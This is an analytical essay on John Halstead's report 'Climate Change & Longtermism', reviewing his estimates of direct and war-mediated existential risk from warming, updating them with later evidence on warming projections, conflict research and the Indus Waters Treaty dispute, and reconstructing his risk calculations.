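# John Halstead on climate change as an indirect existential risk, compared with AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war

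## Setting the question: what Halstead asks, and why he looks past the direct effects of warming

Politicians and campaigners often call climate change an existential threat. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a report of more than 400 pages by John Halstead, a researcher with a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford, examines that claim. Halstead argues that warming will not end civilisation directly. He thinks it could do so only by helping to cause something else, above all a war between major powers, and that this is unlikely too. He concludes that people with spare time or money would do more good by devoting it to reducing the risks from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war than to climate change.

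In his announcement, *Climate Change & Longtermism: new book-length report* (2022), Halstead dates the report to 2021. It was part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's defence of longtermism, the view that influencing the future thousands of years ahead and beyond is a key moral priority now. Halstead is hardly hostile to climate work. He had earlier worked at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and helped set up its Climate Change Fund, which has moved millions of dollars to climate charities. Nineteen named reviewers commented on the report, from professors of climate science to a member of Extinction Rebellion. Most of them work on the climate, the economy or food, and only one, Cullen Hendrix, lists a school of international studies as his affiliation. That makes the review of international politics somewhat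 limited for an argument that ends up depending on war.

Halstead has since moved to AI, one of the fields he ranks above climate. According to his staff page at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, he works on the misuse of AI and the use of cost-benefit analysis in AI policy. His writing there includes *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, on the danger that specialised AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

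### A question about the next hour and the next pound

Halstead addresses readers who want to do as much good as possible, and asks "what should you do with your time and money right now", given how everyone else already spends theirs. His question is about marginal effort, meaning the next unit of effort rather than the total.

Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world and wants governments and companies to spend more on it, but he denies that one more donor or one more career does the most good there. Similarly, if a town has forty firefighters and no lifeguard, the next recruit should probably be a lifeguard, even though fire may well be the greater danger. Showing only that climate change is terrible therefore doesn't answer his argument, and a finance minister would learn little from it about how to divide a national budget.

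An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or loss of most of humanity's potential. The Second World War was not one, because the world recovered. Direct risk is harm from climate change whose immediate cause is not people harming people, such as a death in a heatwave. Indirect risk is harm whose immediate cause is people harming people and whose ultimate cause is climate change, such as a border war that grows out of failed harvests. A stressor makes a catastrophe from another cause more likely. For example, a drought that topples the government of a nuclear-armed state raises the odds that someone will set off a nuclear bomb.

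Longtermists have unusually strong reasons to care about the climate. Some economists give future welfare less weight simply because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts for more than a hundred deaths in 500 years. Halstead rejects that discount. Carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels, and he expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. But longtermists worry most about losses that humanity could never recover from, and he doubts that warming can cause one directly.

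### How much warming

His case starts with emissions. Under RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario in the climate literature, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere reaches about 900 parts per million (ppm) by 2100, up from 415 ppm when Halstead wrote. He thinks the world will probably avoid that path, because clean technology has become cheaper and governments have acted. Given the policies of 2022, he considered a medium-low path, RCP4.5, the most likely, with about 550 ppm in 2100. That implies around 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and about a 5% chance of 4°C. He put the chance of 6°C, which had once seemed to be above 10%, well below 1%.

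Halstead's headline figure is a 1 in 20 chance of 4°C of warming, but the body of his report gives that chance for 3.5°C. *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks*, a sympathetic blog essay, quotes the passage. If 3.5°C is the better reading, the headline figure slightly overstates the chance of 4°C.

Four years on, the central estimate has held up well. Climate Action Tracker's November update, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The tracker's figure was 2.6°C last year and 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, according to Beament's *World goes over climate cliff* (2026). The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) estimate is slightly higher. Its latest Emissions Gap Report projects 2.8°C on current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World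 on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported in October. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C the year before, though a change of method accounted for a third of the overall fall in that edition's projections, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* (2025).

Halstead expected climate policy to strengthen, and that expectation has held up less well. His example was the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of American clean-energy subsidies that the Senate passed while he was writing. Congress has since dismantled much of it. A July 2025 budget law ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for the wind and solar credits. Climate Action Tracker describes the United States as rolling back its climate action "at a staggering level" and judges that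 action worldwide has stalled for five consecutive years.

The effect on warming is smaller than that language suggests. By the tracker's estimate, removing America's emissions pledges from the calculation adds only 0.06 to 0.07°C to warming by 2100. Technology has also partly made up for missing policy, with clean sources meeting all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit* (2026). The evidence since 2022 therefore supports Halstead's figure of 2.7°C and doesn't justify lowering it.

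### What the warming would do

Economists estimate the damage in two ways, with very different results. In bottom-up studies, they add up the losses in each sector, such as those from floods, reduced harvests, heat deaths and the cost of cooling. Halstead tabulates six of these studies, in which 4°C of warming costs between about 2% and 6% of world GDP in 2100, and he settles on roughly 5%. In top-down studies, economists look for a statistical link between temperature and total output, and some find losses of about 25%. In the best-known of these, from 2015, Burke and colleagues found a loss of around 23% at 4°C, with a 5% chance that it reaches 60%.

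Halstead prefers the bottom-up figures because the top-down results vary widely with the statistical assumptions and leave out several kinds of harm. He acknowledges that the bottom-up studies are incomplete too. None of the six covers conflict or tipping points (thresholds past which part of the climate system shifts abruptly), and only two put a value on illness and death in themselves. He expects their estimates to be too low.

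The dispute matters less for Halstead's purpose than it may seem, because all of these losses are relative to a future without warming, not to today. Suppose income per person would otherwise grow to four times its present level by 2100. A loss of 5% would leave it at 3.8 times the present level, 23% at about 3.1 times, and 60% at 1.6 times. Even the largest loss, though it means forgoing a great deal of wealth, would not be a collapse. This conclusion depends on growth, however. In the slowest-growing of the standard scenarios, the average person in 2100 is not much richer than today even before any climate damage, and the top-down loss could leave the world poorer than it is now. Averages also hide the people Halstead worries about most. Many poor countries have never had sustained growth, and he thinks a significant fraction of them may end up worse off than today.

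The tipping point with the most new evidence is a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps western Europe mild. Halstead gives a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C of warming, based on climate models, and adds that the models probably understate it. Recent work casts doubt on tying the chance to a temperature. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes how researchers at Utrecht University ran one climate model twice. The circulation stayed stable even at 5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 ppm a year, but it collapsed at around 2°C when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 ppm a year, which is close to today's pace.

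If the real ocean behaves like that model, collapse is part of the most likely future rather than a one-in-twenty risk. But this is a single model, and specialists remain split. In *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report on a June workshop of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken but were largely divided on whether it will tip under realistic emissions. The experts also judged the statistical early-warning signals of a collapse unfit for real-world use. Given this uncertainty, a range as narrow as 1–5% is hard to defend.

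A higher figure would still barely change the case on extinction, because a collapse would not make the planet uninhabitable. It would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa, with what Halstead calls "potentially dire humanitarian implications". A collapse would matter for the indirect risk, since India is one of the places where he thinks failing harvests might contribute to a war.

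### Could warming kill everyone?

Halstead thinks the most plausible way for warming to cause extinction directly is a feedback that keeps heating the planet without further human action. In a moist greenhouse, the average surface temperature reaches about 67°C, compared with 15°C today, and the oceans slowly escape into space. In a runaway greenhouse, water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans boil away.

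Halstead argues that there is not enough fuel in the ground to cause either a runaway or a moist greenhouse. Burning all recoverable coal, oil and gas, up to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 ppm. In the modelling work he reviews, a runaway needs at least 3,000 ppm. The closest result is from Ramirez and colleagues, whose 2014 model came near a runaway at 3,300 ppm on what they called "the most alarmist assumptions possible". In 2016, Popp and colleagues found a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm, but they modelled an imaginary planet covered by an ocean 50 metres deep, and Halstead's correction for this raises the threshold to about 4,400 ppm. The Earth's past also supports his argument. Some 56 million years ago, temperatures were about 17°C above pre-industrial levels and carbon dioxide was above 2,000 ppm, but no runaway followed.

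Halstead then estimates the risk in three ways. Each time, he multiplies the chance that emissions ever get high enough to risk deadly warming by the chance that this warming follows, and he assumes that it would kill everyone.

| Route to extinction | Chance that emissions go high enough | Chance of the deadly warming if they do | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 (burning all recoverable fossil fuels) | 10% | 1 in 5 million |
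| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 (the same) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Break-up of low clouds that reflect sunlight | 1 in 100,000 (passing 1,200 ppm) | 50% | 1 in 200,000 |

Several of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Halstead took the 10% from one researcher he consulted, and thinks it is too high. He does not believe that 10°C of warming would kill everyone, because destroying food production in the main farming regions would take more than 20°C. The cloud scenario comes from a 2019 study by Schneider and colleagues, in which the loss of clouds adds 8°C to about 5°C of earlier warming. Scientists disagree about whether that would happen, which is why he uses 50%.

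The emissions column is the weak one. Its figures come from Halstead's own rough model of a world that stops decarbonising for centuries, and he found no published estimates to check them against. The answer also depends almost entirely on them. Elsewhere in the report he says only that the chance of passing 1,200 ppm by 2100 is "probably below 0.1%". If the bottom row used 0.1% instead of 1 in 100,000, the answer would be 1 in 2,000. The 0.1% is an upper bound, not his estimate, but the change shows how much of the reassurance depends on a single guess.

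The climate models may also be wrong in some way nobody has thought of. In a 2012 review that Halstead quotes, Goldblatt and Watson thought a runaway greenhouse effect unlikely to be possible even in principle, but would not rule out a jump to a much warmer state. Halstead replies that the unknown risks run in both directions, since without our emissions the world might slide into an ice age, which would also threaten civilisation. That is a fair point about whether emissions raise or lower the total danger, but it does not make extinction by heat any less likely, and an estimate of 1 in 5 million leaves almost no room for error in the science behind it.

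Even so, only a large error would bring the direct risk close to that of the dangers Halstead ranks higher. In *The Precipice* (2020), for which Halstead did some of the climate research, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Halstead objects that burning all the fuel would take about 400 years, so the risk within one century must be even lower than his own figures for all time. He says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000.

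All of these numbers are for extinction, but an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Halstead offers an argument about that risk but no calculation. Even if the clouds did break up, he expects famine on an enormous scale, with farming still possible at higher latitudes and civilisation "greatly diminished" but surviving. For thousands of years afterwards, it would be much harder to rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic, so warming would be a stressor rather than the direct cause of a permanent collapse.

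His best guess for the indirect risk, about 1 in 100,000, is only twice the highest figure in the table. But he can use physical limits, such as the amount of carbon in the ground and the temperature at which wheat dies, to bound the direct risks. No such limits apply to what governments with nuclear weapons might do to one another in a hotter world, and if climate change could end civilisation, it would have to be through their actions.

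## Tracing the path from warming to war between major powers

Warming could cause a war between major powers only indirectly. It would have to destabilise countries or set them at odds over something such as water, and that trouble would have to turn into fighting between major powers. Halstead counts the US and other NATO members, China, Russia and India as major powers, and he also discusses Pakistan. Researchers have written a great deal about warming and civil war, but much less about warming and war between states. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, found little evidence in its 2022 assessment that the climate has caused any war between states. Halstead therefore has to combine research from separate fields to trace the path.

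### From warming to civil war

The estimate Halstead examines most closely comes from a 2009 study of Africa by the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues. They compared each country's hotter years with its own cooler years between 1981 and 2002, so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. They found that each extra degree raised the risk of civil war by 4.5 percentage points. They projected about 50% more civil war in Africa by 2030, even if incomes grew by 2% a year and democracy kept spreading.

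Halvard Buhaug of the Peace Research Institute Oslo replied that large civil conflicts in Africa had fallen by about half between 2002 and 2008, although the continent kept warming. When Burke's team extended their own data to 2008, the relationship between temperature and war disappeared. They attributed this to faster economic growth and more democracy. Halstead finds that unconvincing, because the original paper had said warming would probably outweigh both. Growth exceeded the optimistic scenario, but democracy spread more slowly than the scenario assumed.

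The result also depends on what counts as a civil war. Burke's team counted a country as at war only in years with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Sierra Leone's war lasted from 1991 to 2000, but in their data it covers only 1998 and 1999. With a threshold of 500 or 2,000 deaths, the effect of temperature is close to zero. It is hard to see why heat would matter at one threshold and not at the other two.

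Solomon Hsiang and Kyle Meng defended the study in 2014, arguing that the estimates using other definitions are so imprecise that they are statistically compatible with Burke's. Halstead answers that this test favours whoever publishes first, since Burke's data could not have refuted Buhaug's null result if Buhaug had published before him. He is right that the defence doesn't rescue the original finding, but imprecise estimates near zero don't show that temperature has no effect. Halstead also thinks the Oslo researchers never properly answered the economists' criticism of their own methods, such as adjusting for income when the climate itself affects income.

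*Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) pooled many studies and found that each standard deviation of warming raises conflict between groups by 11.3%. A standard deviation measures how much the temperature in a place normally varies over a given period, so a one-degree change that is small for a week in an American county can be very large for a year in an African country. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) projected that inhabited places would warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Taking the 11.3% at face value, Halstead calculates that 2°C of warming would increase the risk of civil conflict by about 50%, and 4°C by about 100%.

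He thinks the true effect is at most half as large, mainly because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results rather than null ones. The 2015 review found signs of this bias but didn't correct for it. None of its temperature studies found a negative effect, though with an average effect this small, chance alone should have produced a few. In psychology, pooled studies have shown effects nearly three times as large as those in big, pre-registered replications. Halstead also questions the review's coding, which counted two papers on how bad weather led to democratic reform as evidence of conflict. Seven of the ten studies of temperature and civil conflict covered Africa, although Asia had nearly half of the world's active civil wars in 2014.

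Halstead's own estimate is that conflict increases by about 5% for each standard deviation rise in temperature. From this he calculates that 5°C of warming would mean 40% more civil conflict in Africa by 2100. At the 2.7°C that now seems most likely, the same rate gives roughly 20%. He makes an error in converting these percentages to deaths. Starting from about 5,000 battle deaths a year in Africa, he gets 40,000 from the 2015 estimate and 6,000 from his own, but the correct figures are about 9,400 and 7,000. The gap between the two estimates is therefore much smaller than he suggests.

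Newer work by the same economists is closer to his view. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, repeated the analysis with a far larger sample and found smaller effects. In *Climate change and conflict*, a column about the update, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel put the increase in group conflict by 2050 at 4.9% to 9.8%. The International Growth Centre, a development research organisation, summarises the result as about 2.5% more violence between groups for a moderate worsening of the climate. If "moderate" means one standard deviation, as seems likely from the numbers, 2.5% is half of Halstead's figure. The comparison with the old 11.3% is less exact, because the new average seems to include rainfall, and Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe the temperature effects as only "somewhat smaller" than before.

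Other recent evidence is less comforting. Researchers at Rice University analysed conflicts between 1950 and 2023 and found that two natural cycles in ocean temperature, El Niño and the Indian Ocean Dipole, affect the risk of armed conflict. According to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* (2026), the risk rises especially once drought passes a critical threshold in vulnerable parts of Africa and Southeast Asia. The university's summary, *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, adds that the effects vary by region. Halstead had doubted an earlier El Niño finding because other researchers could not reproduce it, so this study weakens one of his objections. However, the study concerns swings that last a year or two, and people may adapt to slow warming in ways they cannot adapt to a sudden drought.

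Halstead wrote that conflict of all kinds had declined a lot since the Second World War, but that global trend has also reversed. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, counted 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record. Neither this record nor the fall in African wars after 2002 is enough to show whether warming contributes to conflict.

Both camps agree that other causes of civil conflict matter more than climate. In a 2019 survey of experts, including Burke and Buhaug, most attributed around 10% of the risk of civil conflict so far to the climate, and they ranked poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent wars above it. Without counting the effects of climate, another group of Oslo researchers projected that civil conflict in Africa would rise by 200% by 2100 if development stalls, five times the increase Halstead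 expects from 5°C of warming. He concludes that warming will mainly add to the danger in countries that stay poor and dependent on farming.

### From upheaval to war between states

Halstead considers four ways in which climate damage could push states into war: shared water, economic distress, civil conflict and migration.

States have rarely fought over water. Aaron Wolf and colleagues catalogued dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 2000 and found no formal war. Of 37 acute clashes, 30 were between Israel and its neighbours, and those ended in 1970. Cooperation was far more common, and the same pattern appears in later data. War is also an expensive way to get water. An Israeli military analyst told Wolf that a week of fighting would cost as much as five desalination plants. This is good evidence that scarcity alone doesn't lead to war, but it comes from a cooler period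 than the one Halstead is asking about. Poor farming countries also cannot afford to irrigate their fields with desalinated water.

The evidence on whether economic distress leads to war is mixed. Leaders might start a war to distract the public from hard times, but wars also cost money, which is easier to raise in good times. Joshua Goldstein found that the most severe wars between 1495 and 1975 mostly came during economic upswings, and William Thompson found no connection between business cycles and the outbreak of war from 1792 to 1973. We can learn little from these studies about a country whose harvests keep getting worse for fifty years.

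The best evidence is for a path through civil conflict. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found in 2008 that a civil war in one country raises the chance of a militarised dispute with another by 50% to 80%. In a militarised dispute, a state threatens, displays or uses force, usually stopping short of war. These disputes arise when neighbours intervene or the fighting spills over the border. Revolutions seem especially dangerous. Of nine violent revolutions between 1789 and 1979, six led to a war within five years.

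Even so, the effect shrinks at each step. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of being in a civil war in any given year, warming raises this to 14%, and a civil war makes a dispute with a neighbour 80% more likely. The country's overall risk of a dispute then rises by only about 3% in relative terms, and most disputes don't become wars. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why Halstead can accept each link and still expect warming to have a small effect on the risk of war between major powers.

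Syria's civil war is the usual example of how warming could lead to war between major powers. Some scholars argue that a multi-year drought, made worse by climate change, drove farmers into the cities and helped start the war. Others blame the government's policies and say that the migration began before the drought. The IPCC called the research inconclusive, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's research review, *Climate and Conflict* (2025), still reports disagreement about how much climate migration contributes to wars of this kind. The war did draw in two nuclear powers. The US and Russia armed opposing sides, and American commandos destroyed a force of Russian mercenaries, but Halstead thinks the risk of open war between the two countries still seemed small.

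Migration could also cause wars directly. Idean Salehyan found in 2008 that the baseline risk of a militarised dispute between two neighbouring countries is about 1.2% when neither is democratic or in a civil war. Another 100,000 refugees crossing the border raise that risk by about one percentage point, nearly doubling it. India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, after millions had fled the Pakistani army, fits this pattern. But people escaping floods and droughts mostly stay in their own country and often return home soon. The IPCC found no established link between international migration and conflict. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict* (Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) found no general effect of climate-related migration on conflict either, but it also found large gaps in the evidence.

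### The rivalries between major powers

Halstead then asks what is most likely to make each of four pairs of countries fight. The forecasts below come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. They cover different periods and kinds of conflict, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Rivalry | Forecast in August 2022 | Main source of danger | What warming adds, according to Halstead |
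|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 16% chance of war before 2035 | China's rise; Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands | Almost nothing |
| US and Russia | 25% chance of war before 2050 | NATO's expansion or Russian nationalism; nuclear accidents | Almost nothing |
| India and China | 20% chance of war before 2035 | A disputed border | A little, through unrest in India |
| India and Pakistan | 61% chance of a conflict killing at least 100 people by 2050 | Kashmir and a long history of war | More than in the others, but still little |

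Many scholars think war is most likely when a rising power approaches the strength of the leading one. The leading power may be tempted to strike while it is still ahead, and the rising power cannot credibly promise to behave well later. Warming would hardly change this balance between the US and China. Even in the most pessimistic economic study, 4°C of warming has only small effects on either country's prospects. Warming also has little to do with China's claim to Taiwan.

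Scholars disagree about why Russia invaded Ukraine. Some blame NATO's expansion and others Russian nationalism, but climate plays little role in either account. Halstead's own Syrian example complicates this, because a drought that matters little in Washington or Moscow could still bring down a government elsewhere, and the two powers could end up on opposite sides of the war that follows. His pair-by-pair review of the rivalries makes this path easy to overlook. He also leaves out the Arctic, where melting ice is opening sea routes along Russia's coast.

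India and China fought over their border in 1962, and soldiers from both sides died there in 2020. Halstead thinks China is rich enough to adapt to the likely warming. He sees unrest in India as the only plausible path to war, since few people displaced by climate change would cross from one country into the other.

### India, Pakistan and the Indus

Halstead considers India and Pakistan the most likely case of warming leading to war between major powers. They share a border, have fought repeatedly and both claim Kashmir. Both have nuclear weapons, which make war less likely but far more dangerous. About 40% of workers in each country are in farming, and both countries are already hot.

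Estimates of the economic damage again depend on the method. Bottom-up studies estimate that 2.5°C of warming would reduce income per person in 2100 by 4% to 8% in India and 4% to 5% in Pakistan, while the best-known top-down study estimates a 50% reduction in both. Even with the larger loss, both countries would be several times richer than today in the growth scenario Halstead uses.

Halstead argues that even if 4°C of warming cost 40% of GDP, a 5% chance of it makes the expected cost only about 2%. But this leaves out the damage in the other 95% of cases. If those cost 4% to 8% of GDP, as the bottom-up studies he prefers estimate for 2.5°C, the total expected loss is roughly 6% to 10%. That is small next to the growth he assumes, but hardly negligible. Averages may also be the wrong measure, since a single failed monsoon could unsettle a government more than a slow loss of income.

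Halstead pointed out that the commission managing the Indus rivers had survived two wars between India and Pakistan. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the water but flow through India first. India has since suspended the treaty. It did so in April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. Two weeks later, the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for several days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The newsletter Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) reported on 1 December that the ceasefire had held.

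India still treats the treaty as suspended. In 2025, a court of arbitration in The Hague found that India could not suspend it unilaterally (Dawn, *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case*). On 31 August 2026, the court ruled that the treaty remains fully in force and told India to limit work on a hydroelectric dam (The Straits Times, *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says*, 2026). India rejected the ruling and doesn't recognise the court. Its terms were unchanged in October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). In November, India and Pakistan argued over the rivers at the UN Security Council.

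There is no sign that climate change caused the suspension or the fighting. India says it will not restore the treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ends its support for cross-border terrorism (The Free Press Journal, *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*, 2026). Climate change does matter for what a new agreement should contain. Pratap (2026) writes that India seems determined to modify the treaty and that the two countries need to cooperate so that the treaty can address climate change.

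So far, India has also gained little water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. According to Global Rift, a tunnel India plans to build would divert about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab, one of the three western rivers. That is around 1.4% of the three rivers' combined flow.

These events fit Halstead's claim that states rarely go to war over water, since India and Pakistan fought over an attack in Kashmir and the rivers became a means of pressure. But they count against his use of the Indus as evidence that cooperation survives hostility. The commission had last met in May 2022, before he published. India has also stopped sharing data on floods and river flows, which makes it harder for Pakistan to tell a drought from a deliberate cut. Halstead lists misreading a rival's intentions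 among the main causes of war, and Pakistan has warned that it would treat stopping its water as an act of war. Warming could now add to the danger by making the rivers less predictable, even if India takes no more water than before.

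## Putting a number on the indirect risk

Halstead starts with the existential risk from great power war this century and asks how much of it climate change could account for. His best guess is that this indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000. He warns that such figures can look more precise than they are, and that readers may anchor on them even if nobody has scrutinised the model. He publishes them because people who avoid numbers still have to judge which dangers matter most, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree.

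### What war between major powers adds

The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so even a war ten times as severe would leave most people alive. Halstead therefore treats Great Power War as a stressor. Governments at war, or afraid of one, build weapons they might not otherwise have built. The US developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but both built hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union also built a huge biological weapons programme.

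In his report for *What We Owe the Future*, Halstead uses two estimates of this effect. Toby Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, or 17%, and guessed that a tenth of it would disappear if the major powers were certain not to fight one another. On that view, Great Power War accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. Stephen Clare, in an analysis for the Forethought Foundation, a longtermist research group, estimated 1% to 2%.

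Clare reached his estimate by multiplying probabilities. He put the chance of a serious war between major powers by 2100 at about 35%, and thought it more likely than not that someone would invent a transformative new weapon. If there is a war, he gave a 30–70% chance that someone uses the weapon and a 0.5–25% chance that its use causes an existential catastrophe. Without a war, his ranges were 5–30% and 0.1–15%. With 50% for the invention and the midpoint of each range, a war raises the chance of catastrophe from about 0.7% to about 3.2%, so a 35% chance of war adds just under one percentage point. Nuclear weapons contribute little to Clare's total because he thinks a nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone.

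The agreement between Ord and Clare is weaker support than it looks. Clare's total depends almost entirely on his guess, made without data, about how dangerous future weapons will be. *Great power conflict*, a page by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives his later and much wider range of 0.05% to 2% over the next century. He has also accepted that his earlier estimates of how likely a war is to kill everyone were too high, because they relied on a single statistical model of war deaths. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own warning that his numbers are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". If war adds 0.05 percentage points instead of 1.7, every figure that Halstead derives from it shrinks 34-fold.

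Halstead adds that the winner of a war might dominate the world and fix its own values permanently, which he thinks could matter about as much as the risk of extinction from war. Clare rates this risk far lower, at around 1 in 10,000 even if a war breaks out. He gives a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world, and a 1% chance that its rule then becomes permanent.

### Which rivalry feeds which danger

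Halstead lists Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century as 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 3% for unforeseen technologies, 3% for other human-made dangers and 0.1% for nuclear war. Since most of the risk comes from AI, a war matters most if it involves the countries that build advanced AI.

Halstead thinks that means the US and China. In figures from 2022 or earlier, they produced about 60% of all AI publications and 90% of the highly cited ones. Frontier AI is still concentrated there in late 2026, with American companies building the strongest models and Chinese companies some months behind. Halstead worries that rising tension could push both countries into a race in which they neglect safety, or that the winner could misuse what it builds. He thinks warming barely affects their rivalry, so he concludes that it barely affects the risk from AI.

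Nuclear risk comes mainly from the US and Russia, which hold the vast majority of the world's warheads, though Halstead notes that China is likely to enlarge its arsenal. He thinks climate change matters little to the US-Russia rivalry too.

The risk from biological weapons is harder to attribute to one rivalry, because a country doesn't have to be rich to make them. The Soviet programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 9,000 scientists at its height and worked on smallpox and anthrax. Terrorists might also release a dangerous pathogen deliberately, or one could escape from a public-health laboratory. Most of the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens are in the US, China and the EU. As the technology gets cheaper, Halstead expects more countries to be able to run weapons programmes. He gives the example of a reported collaboration between China and Pakistan, citing an Indian newspaper.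 This is why he gives India and Pakistan a larger share of the biological risk than of the AI risk.

### Reconstructing the pessimistic estimate

Halstead assumes that all of climate's contribution comes through conflict between India and Pakistan or between India and China. For the pessimistic estimate, he prints these assumptions:

- Conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the AI risk that comes from Great Power War, 30% of the biological risk and 20% of the risk from other human-made dangers.
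- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in the two countries.
- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them this century.

The table below is a reconstruction, not Halstead's own calculation. It takes 1.7 percentage points as the total risk from Great Power War and divides this among AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies in the ratio 10:3:3, following Ord's figures.

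| Danger | Risk from Great Power War (percentage points) | Share from India and Pakistan | Risk from India and Pakistan (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.06 | 10% | 0.106 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.32 | 30% | 0.096 |
| Unforeseen technologies | 0.32 | 20% | 0.064 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.266 |

A third of 20% is one fifteenth, so climate change accounts for one fifteenth of the 0.266 percentage points, or about 0.018 points (1 in 5,600). Including Ord's other human-made dangers in the split barely changes this figure.

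The printed assumptions therefore don't produce 1 in 1,000. Halstead says they are only some of his inputs and the rest are in a linked spreadsheet. The missing inputs must have a large effect. To get his figure with everything else in the reconstruction unchanged, we would have to assume that Great Power War adds 9.6 percentage points of existential risk, more than half of Ord's total from all causes. War between India and China must also add some risk, but it could hardly close the gap alone.

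Some of the printed assumptions are also not especially pessimistic. Burke and colleagues' 2015 estimate implies that only 2°C of warming would increase civil conflict by 50%, in which case warming would account for a third of the new total. Halstead thinks the estimate is too high, but a pessimistic case should allow for it being right. The printed chain also covers only risk from civil conflict, which leaves out the danger that India and Pakistan misread each other over the Indus. If that accounted for another 5% of their war risk, the reconstruction would give a risk of about 1 in 3,200.

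### How firm is 1 in 100,000?

Halstead doesn't give the inputs for his best guess of 1 in 100,000. It implies that climate change accounts for about 1/1,700 of the 1.7 percentage points of risk from Great Power War. This would be true if, for example, India's wars accounted for 5% of that risk, civil conflict caused 10% of those wars, and climate change caused 12% of the civil conflict. These values are reasonable, but so are values twice as high, and doubling all three would make the estimate eight times larger.

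Halstead's estimate depends most on his assumption that climate change adds nothing to the US and China's risk of war. If the two countries account for 80% of the AI risk from Great Power War, their share is 0.85 percentage points. If climate change were responsible for just 1% of their risk of war, it would add about 1 in 12,000 to the indirect risk, more than eight times his best guess for the total. A tenth of 1% would add nearly as much as that best guess. Halstead makes a good case that the effect is small, but it is much harder to show that it is below a tenth of 1%.

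Another problem with using a best guess is that someone deciding where to give needs the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. If the pessimistic estimate has a 5% chance of being right and the best guess has a 95% chance, the average risk is about 1 in 17,000.

The model also leaves out most of the harm from a war between India and Pakistan, which Halstead considers the war most likely to result from warming. A nuclear war between them could kill millions of people and hardly affect the result, because he counts only existential catastrophes. That fits his question, but 1 in 100,000 doesn't measure how likely or how harmful such a war would be.

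### Could many failures combine?

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, objects to the structure of the model more than to its inputs. He thinks Halstead looks for a single hazard, such as a pathogen or an AI system, that could kill nearly everyone. Civilisation might instead collapse after several smaller shocks, and a lesser disaster could then kill the survivors or stop them from rebuilding. In that case, climate change could matter by making societies more vulnerable, even if it never caused a war between major powers.

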